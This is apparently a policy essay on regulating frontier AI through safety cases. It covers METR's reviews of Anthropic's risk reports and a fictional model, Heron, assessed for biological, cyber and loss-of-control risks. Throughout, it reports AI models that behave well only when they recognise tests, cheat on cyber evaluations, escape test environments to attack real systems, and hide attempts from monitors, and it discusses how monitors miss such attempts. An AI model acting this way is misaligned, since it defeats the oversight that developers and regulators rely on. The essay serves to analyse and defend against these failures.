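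Haddon-Cave had a similar aim when he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence considered the change and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues. A new name would have changed little, since BAE would still have written the document. Leveson's criticism applies to anyone who judges their own product, whatever the format. But because the case was written down, anyone with the leak records could at least have challenged the word "improbable". Challenging it was the job of QinetiQ, a defence company that the ministry used as its independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

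### How sure does each part have to be?

In 2024 two groups of researchers, one led by Joshua Clymer and the other by Marie Buhl, proposed that developers of frontier AI write safety cases. Both groups pointed to the use of safety cases in other industries. Since then Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

The ransomware case above is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the harm. In a control argument, the model could do it, but safeguards would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could do it, but the developer gives reasons to trust that it won't. As models improve, inability arguments stop being true, and developers have to rely on the other two. These are harder to test, especially trustworthiness arguments, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

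*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident a reader should be in a published inability argument about cyberattacks. It separates the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and is 95% confident in its argument. If the argument is wrong, the risk might be 1 in 100. The average risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000, six times the claimed figure. Most of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so the regulator would learn more by challenging the argument than by asking for a more precise estimate.

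Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such confidence for a small, seven-part piece of the cyber case. If a reader is 95% sure of each part, and the parts are independent, the reader should be only about 70% sure of them all, because 0.95⁷ is about 0.70. To be 95% sure of the whole, the reader needs to be about 99.3% sure of each part. This requirement hardly changes if the parts are not independent, because at worst the doubts add up, and seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%.

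A full case might have 70 parts and would need 99.93% confidence in each. Nobody can be that sure what criminals will do next year. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of the experts who supply the probabilities, so that others could repeat the exercise, but a model can make the same mistake every time. They found it hard to get credible figures but thought that trying to produce them could still improve a safety case.

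Their advice on criticism is more useful to a regulator. They want people inside and outside the company to have the explicit job of finding flaws. The developer then ranks the defeaters by how much damage each would do, how likely it is to prove valid, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the ransomware case, the doubt about amateurs working with the model should rank first, because it could invalidate the whole argument and a short trial could settle it.

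### Arguing from the design or from the tests

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design, and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. In most proposals for AI, the developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits it is only one of their many checks.

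They also criticise a published AI case that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two. A model's failure to reproduce last year's attacks doesn't by itself show that it can't invent a new one, and critics can't challenge that inference unless the case gives a reason for it.

Their complaint about timing is fair, though AI developers can't fully copy the engine makers. An engineer can calculate how strong a fan blade must be to survive a bird strike, but nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Developers can still keep a dated record of choices that affect safety, such as whether they removed virology papers from the training data or checked training tasks for rewards that a model could earn by cheating.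 A regulator could ask for that record, which is harder to produce afterwards than a general statement of commitment to safety.

### Anthropic's claim and METR's answer

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first attempt at such a case for its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. For its review, METR (2025) read unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation.

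By August 2026 Anthropic was less confident and had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight main claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. In Anthropic's wording, each sub-claim makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", provided they wouldn't all mislead for the same reason.

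Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence has a 30% chance of looking reassuring even when a model is severely misaligned. If the four are independent, the chance that they all look reassuring is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If they always fail together, it is still 30%. They could fail together if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, which would distort its results and perhaps those of its predecessors. METR (2026) raised that doubt in March when it reviewed an earlier report, and Anthropic listed it as a limitation in August.

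METR published its answer to the August argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

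They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. For a regulator, this matters more than their agreement with the conclusion. If a dangerous model would have produced much the same test results, good results are weak evidence that this one is safe. Anthropic would have needed evidence that its methods can catch the problem. For example, it could have trained a model to misbehave in secret and checked whether a team that didn't know about the training found out.

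The public version of Anthropic's report left out some evidence. METR read the internal version, and examples in it led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been more reassured than someone who had seen all the evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

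In May, METR (2026) had already found several weaknesses in Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

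METR accepted the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. A regulator should likewise record separately whether the product seems safe and whether the developer made a good enough case for its safety. Otherwise the developer may submit the same poor argument for the next model, when no later evidence is available to support the conclusion.

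### Evidence first, verification later

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks much of the talk about verifying safety claims is premature. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. No company has made public claims that cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can.

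Publication would let rival companies learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them. It would also help outside scientists, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain from speed, join the debate about standards. Finally, it would let people judge the evaluators. If METR published only the words "the risk is low", readers couldn't tell whether it had investigated thoroughly or been lenient with the developer.

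The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Cotra is right that no auditor can verify "our monitoring is robust". But a regulator has to approve or refuse something, and it can't tell from findings alone what the developer thinks they prove. The regulator needs a claim precise enough for evidence to contradict, such as "our monitor catches at least 90% of planted attempts to switch off logging". An outside team could then plant 100 attempts and count how many the monitor catches.

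Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. When METR investigated the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Much more was missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers.

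In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up of its research from AI as large but less than twofold. Its private central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic suspected that this was an overestimate, it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement may have been true, but readers couldn't see how close the estimate was to 2.

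Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, and on 4 December the company declined to give the committee the missing material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason has some merit, since helping rivals go faster could itself increase the risk. Details of gaps in monitoring could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model that read them. But the company also benefits from hiding embarrassing evidence, so it shouldn't make the final decision on what to remove. A regulator could decide instead, much as a judge decides which trade secrets stay out of the public record. The regulator would see everything, as would critics who had signed confidentiality agreements.

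Until then, readers can at least find out whether something is missing. METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted its November assessment and whether the findings depended on what Anthropic removed. In its March review, METR (2026) assessed whether the redactions in Anthropic's own report were justified.

### Who should do the auditing?

The case for outside auditors rests mainly on access and independence. Most of the evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company, and the staff who can see it have a stake in the release. A regulator with a few dozen officials may also lack the expertise to assess that evidence. An auditor who visits several companies can also compare them. If one company's monitor catches 90% of planted attacks and another's catches 60%, the second company should have to explain the difference, even if nobody knows what rate would be safe. In early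 2026 METR carried out a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Access has improved quickly. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. However, the November redactions show that a company can keep considerable control even without a veto.

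Auditors can fail as badly as the companies they check. QinetiQ was nominally independent of BAE. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron, which had hidden debts, went bankrupt the next year, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. An AI company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, or stop granting access after a critical report. The law could prevent this by guaranteeing the auditor access and letting the regulator appoint the auditor, with the developer paying through a levy.

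A regulator could also test the auditors by planting flaws in a practice safety case. Suppose an auditor finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 genuine ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, the auditor found about 80% of the genuine flaws too, so there were probably about 15 genuine flaws and the auditor missed three. An auditor who finds only two of the 10 planted flaws should not be approving models.

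### What makes an argument checkable

A regulator should start by refusing any claim that no test could contradict. In the ransomware case, the developer claimed that its model wouldn't help amateurs, which leaves room to dispute what counts as help. It could instead have claimed that fewer than 1 in 10 amateurs using the model can take over a standard test network within a week. If 30 suitable volunteers all failed, the result would support the claim at 95% confidence. The developer would have had to withdraw the claim if six out of 20 had succeeded.

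The developer should also list its assumptions, for example that volunteers are about as skilled as real amateur criminals or that users can't retrain the model. For each one, it should say how it would find out if the assumption became false. BAE assumed that fuel leaks on the Nimrod were improbable, but the fleet had 40 a year, about one every nine days. Anyone comparing the assumption with the maintenance records would have seen the contradiction within weeks.

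Someone who wants the argument to fail then needs to review it, with access to the model, the raw results and the staff who produced them. The reviewer's pay shouldn't depend on approval, and a regulator might offer a reward for each serious flaw found. The developer should answer every objection in writing, and the regulator should see any that remain unresolved. METR found the miscounted survey answer because it was checking the evidence as well as the conclusion.

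Finally, the argument needs an expiry condition. British offshore operators have to review their safety cases thoroughly at least every five years, which would be far too long for AI. Suppose a model scores 12 points below the level at which its safety case fails, and better prompting has typically raised the scores of released models by 3 points a month. The case holds for about four months. It should lapse sooner if the developer gives the model a powerful new tool or if somebody publishes a reliable way round its safeguards. The EU's code already calls for developers to state the conditions under which their justification would fail. When one of those conditions occurs, access to the model should also stop or narrow unless the developer has a new case ready.

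An expiry date doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, so the argument for publishing them has to hold for any tool or retraining method that users might reasonably be expected to have while copies remain in use, which is much harder to support. If a model stays on the company's own computers, the developer can tie the expiry to whichever part of the argument the conclusion most depends on. METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because of their limited capabilities, so that conclusion shouldn't carry over to a more capable model without a new argument.

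## A worked example: evidence for biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control

Suppose a developer asks a regulator to approve Heron, a new general-purpose model. Heron can write and run software, browse the web and work unsupervised for hours. The developer will keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through a website. Nobody has a credible estimate of the probability that Heron will contribute to a catastrophe, so the regulator has told the developer not to submit one.

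Heron is fictional, and no regulator has adopted the package of evidence below. The package combines methods that regulators of drugs, chemicals, crops, nuclear sites and oil platforms already use. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to choose and defend its own.

| | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The public can't get expert help from Heron with a listed set of dangerous virus work | With its safeguards on, users can't make Heron break into a hardened test network | The company's monitors stop at least 99% of Heron's attempts to leave a test environment or disable logging |
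| Evidence | Access limited to registered laboratories; attacks on the filters by outside specialists | Runs on the same network with safeguards off and on | Attempts planted by outsiders; simulations; a search of past transcripts |
| Figures | Specialists who got through, out of all who tried | Successful runs, out of all runs started; cost per run | Planted attempts stopped, out of all planted; simulated tasks with forbidden actions, out of all simulated |
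| Grounds for refusal | A specialist gets through within 40 hours, or the developer relies on tests of older models | A run succeeds with the safeguards on, or the developer leaves out runs | The monitors miss part of Heron's work, or nobody has measured how much they catch |
| Approval ends if | Somebody publishes a reliable way past the filters | The same happens, or somebody steals the weights | Outsiders discover a serious incident that the monitors missed |

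A substantially stronger version of Heron, or a powerful new tool for it, would need a new approval for all three risks.

### Biology: what a trial of 153 novices can't prove

Heron's developer would rather not restrict its help with biology at all. It could cite the best public evidence that chatbots don't enable novices to do a virologist's work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Neither group received laboratory instructions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

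Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Their overestimate is a good reason to prefer a trial to expert opinion when judging how much AI helps.

The regulator still shouldn't accept this result as evidence about Heron. The trial was too small to settle the question even for 2025 models. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

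AI also seems to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Where the models helped least, they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Later models may well make fewer such mistakes, and some newer tools built for biology already do. Users may also get better at using the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

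A disappointing result can go out of date quickly. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while more recent ones speed them up. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

Heron therefore starts in the high hazard band, like a chemical of unknown potency, and only registered laboratories may use its expert help with viruses. The developer can move Heron to a lower band if a new trial on Heron itself rules out a large effect, which is harder than failing to find one. Suppose the regulator's limit is a doubling of novices' success, 6.6% of novices succeed without Heron, and Heron makes no difference. The developer would need about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. It would need fewer if it agreed with the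 regulator beforehand to count intermediate steps, which more people complete.

Until then the case depends on the filters. Suppose 20 outside specialists each spend 40 hours trying to get past them, and all fail. The true success rate among similar specialists could still be as high as 14%, so the regulator should also ask what the developer will do when somebody succeeds. The specialists shouldn't rely on handwritten prompts alone. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates prompts for getting past even the best-defended systems.

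Registration may also have a gap, because restricting a tool to registered laboratories would achieve little if the public version of Heron could rebuild it. In October AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The developer should have to run that test on Heron before the regulator relies on registration.

None of this would justify publishing Heron's weights. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, and AISI found that this worked well for downloadable models of proteins. But further training by users might undo this protection.

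### Cyber: twelve successes in twelve runs

For cyberattacks, the regulator can use a test that the developer didn't write. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find. These details and the figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

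| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the best model AISI had tested, completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, according to AISI.

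A result like this can place a model in a hazard band. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The Astra models did something close to that on Zero Energy, where they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

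GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is probably above 78%, since a lower rate would produce 12 straight successes less than 5% of the time. Estimating the probability of a disaster is much harder, because the harm also depends on how many criminals can use the model without its safeguards, how many real companies have similar networks, and how fast their security staff react. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security staff and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If one analyst assumed 10 attackers and another assumed 10,000, their estimates of the damage could differ a thousandfold, and both would fit AISI's result.

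Other tests are less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. A regulator can respond to such mixed evidence with the strict default from chemicals regulation. OpenAI did something similar before it launched Astra. It could not rule out the "Critical" level, so it tested its safeguards more heavily.

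A model's failure on the test is weaker evidence than a pass. AISI has shown that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a developer could get a reassuring failure by stopping the test early. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the regulator needs the transcripts to see how a model got in. The "11 of 11" result for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs. Heron's developer should have to report every run it starts, because otherwise it could abandon unfavourable runs and leave them out of its results.

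AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the tests were run with the cyber safeguards disabled, so they don't show what the public versions can do. Heron's developer therefore has to repeat the runs with the safeguards on, while outsiders look for ways past them. If 60 such runs all fail, the success rate for attackers like those outsiders is probably below 5%. Sixty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $10,000. Criminals with a stolen copy and similar computing costs could make 60 unrestricted attempts for the same money, so the approval has to end if the weights are stolen.

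### Loss of control: what four incidents leave out

Nobody can show that Heron will never act against its developer's wishes, and METR found Anthropic's evidence on a similar question far from adequate. Heron's developer therefore makes a narrower claim about its monitors. The incidents of 2026 are a poor basis for estimating how often Heron's predecessors have misbehaved, which a regulator might also want to know.

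Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error in the test environment let them connect. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved.

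OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, during evaluations called ExploitGym. The forum user dprkay links to OpenAI's account in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

Four models in 481 million transcripts is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no route to the internet and no reason to attack anything. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model could have done harm, which can't be worked out from the number of transcripts searched. The numerator is also unclear. It could be four models or at least seven runs, since Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs and the other three models in at least one each.

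The regulator should ask for the cause of each incident as well as the total. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack simulated targets but attacked real ones, which is mainly evidence of careless test design. An agent that breaks out of a properly closed environment is more worrying.

Suppose one company's agents cause 20 incidents in a year and its monitors catch 90% of them, while a second company's agents cause 40 and its monitors catch 30%. The first company reports 18 incidents and the second reports 12. A regulator who judged them by these counts would favor the second company, which had twice as many incidents, and would give every developer a reason to monitor less carefully.

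Outsiders can measure detection by planting attempts without warning the people who run the monitors. If they plant 300 and the monitors stop them all, the monitors probably miss fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. The regulator can then correct the incident counts by dividing each by the detection rate. In the example above, 18 divided by 0.9 is 20, and 12 divided by 0.3 is 40. The correction is too small if real attempts are harder to spot than planted ones, as they would be if a model were trying to hide its attempts.

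Even a 99% detection rate may not be enough. Suppose Heron tries something forbidden in 2 of every 1,000 simulated tasks, and the company gives it a million tasks a month. If real work resembles the simulations, Heron would make about 2,000 attempts a month, and the monitors would miss about 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on what Heron could do in those 20 cases. The regulator could insist that Heron never has permission to change the monitoring system or train its own successor.

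Simulations have a known number of runs, so the regulator can compare Heron with its predecessor. In September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But agents can find out a lot about a test. When AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment, it identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures. If Heron can recognise simulations, it may behave better in them than in real use, so its figures may be too low.

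After its incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks an agent's action before it runs if the agent seems to be trying to escape. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes running monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations. Where Anthropic had used its own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems, although models had used several setup mistakes. This evidence is useful, but how useful depends on how many escapes the monitors would have caught.

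Heron's monitors also have to cover tests that other organisations run. The faulty environment was in a partner's test, and government testers can make mistakes too. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If Heron's developer monitors only its own staff's work, the regulator should refuse approval until the monitoring also covers outside tests.

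### Seven weeks for a year's progress

All three submissions go out of date as models improve. Cotra and Denain found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before. If Heron's developer submitted six-month-old test results, they would be as out of date by this measure as three-and-a-half-year-old results used to be.

The biology trial ended in August 2025. Since then, on the same trend lines, log-perplexity on OpenAI's code has fallen by about as much as it would have in six years at the old rate. This is a strong reason to run a new trial before assuming that novices still gain little, even though better prediction of code doesn't translate directly into better laboratory advice.

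The forum user gw objects in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the faster fall may be a one-off. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the improvement may reflect two years of research being applied at once. If so, progress could slow again. Heron's approval should therefore last for a fixed period, say six months, and end sooner if an agreed set of tests shows a material rise in ability. The developer would have to run those tests on the finished model because, as Kaplan points out, the loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

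Estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing have also become outdated quickly. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long each task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the length grows 2.8 times if it doubles every 8 months and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. A regulator who had used the first estimate to set an expiry date would have set it too late.

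A test becomes less informative once models pass it every time. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy on every attempt, so the success rate can no longer show which is stronger, though the median cost fell by about 60% from one to the next. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The regulator would need to start building Heron's next test before Heron passed the current one.

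### What the package costs

The delay would vary greatly between the three risks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the participants were still at work. Under the strict default, the developer could sell Heron to programmers and students during a trial that long, and only novices who wanted help with dangerous viruses would have to wait.

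Publishing evidence can also reveal confidential information. When OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures, he acknowledged, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought shared safety measures justified the disclosure. A regulator could publish less detail about Heron, for example that 20 specialists each spent 40 hours trying to get past the filters and none succeeded. It should keep successful attack prompts secret until the developer has fixed the weakness, since criminals could copy them.

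People who can judge the evidence may be the scarcest resource. AISI needed five months and the help of a security firm and a government agency to produce one test network. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff to cover every kind of risk. Regulators can't simply hire consultants to apply a standard method, because Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. Governments could share tests instead. AISI and its American counterpart have already jointly assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3.

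Finally, the package favours large firms. A trial with 700 participants and the same schedule as Hong and colleagues' would take about 109,000 participant-hours. At $25 an hour, that would cost $2.7 million, excluding the laboratory. A start-up might be unable to afford this, so its model would stay in the high band even if it was not dangerous.

Developers could share the cost. Participants in the 2025 trial used models from three companies, and the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A regulator could commission one trial for each generation of models and charge developers in proportion to revenue. But if participants can switch between models, as they could in 2025, the results won't show which company's model helped them. To judge Heron alone, the regulator would need a separate group that used only Heron.

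Cyber tests are easier to share. Once a government has built a test network, a small developer pays only for its own runs, and a model that makes little progress on an easy network, even with generous computing power, needn't be tested on a hard one. Start-ups that build on downloadable models might not keep that exemption for long. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones was narrower than in 2025. It estimates that recent downloadable models perform about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.
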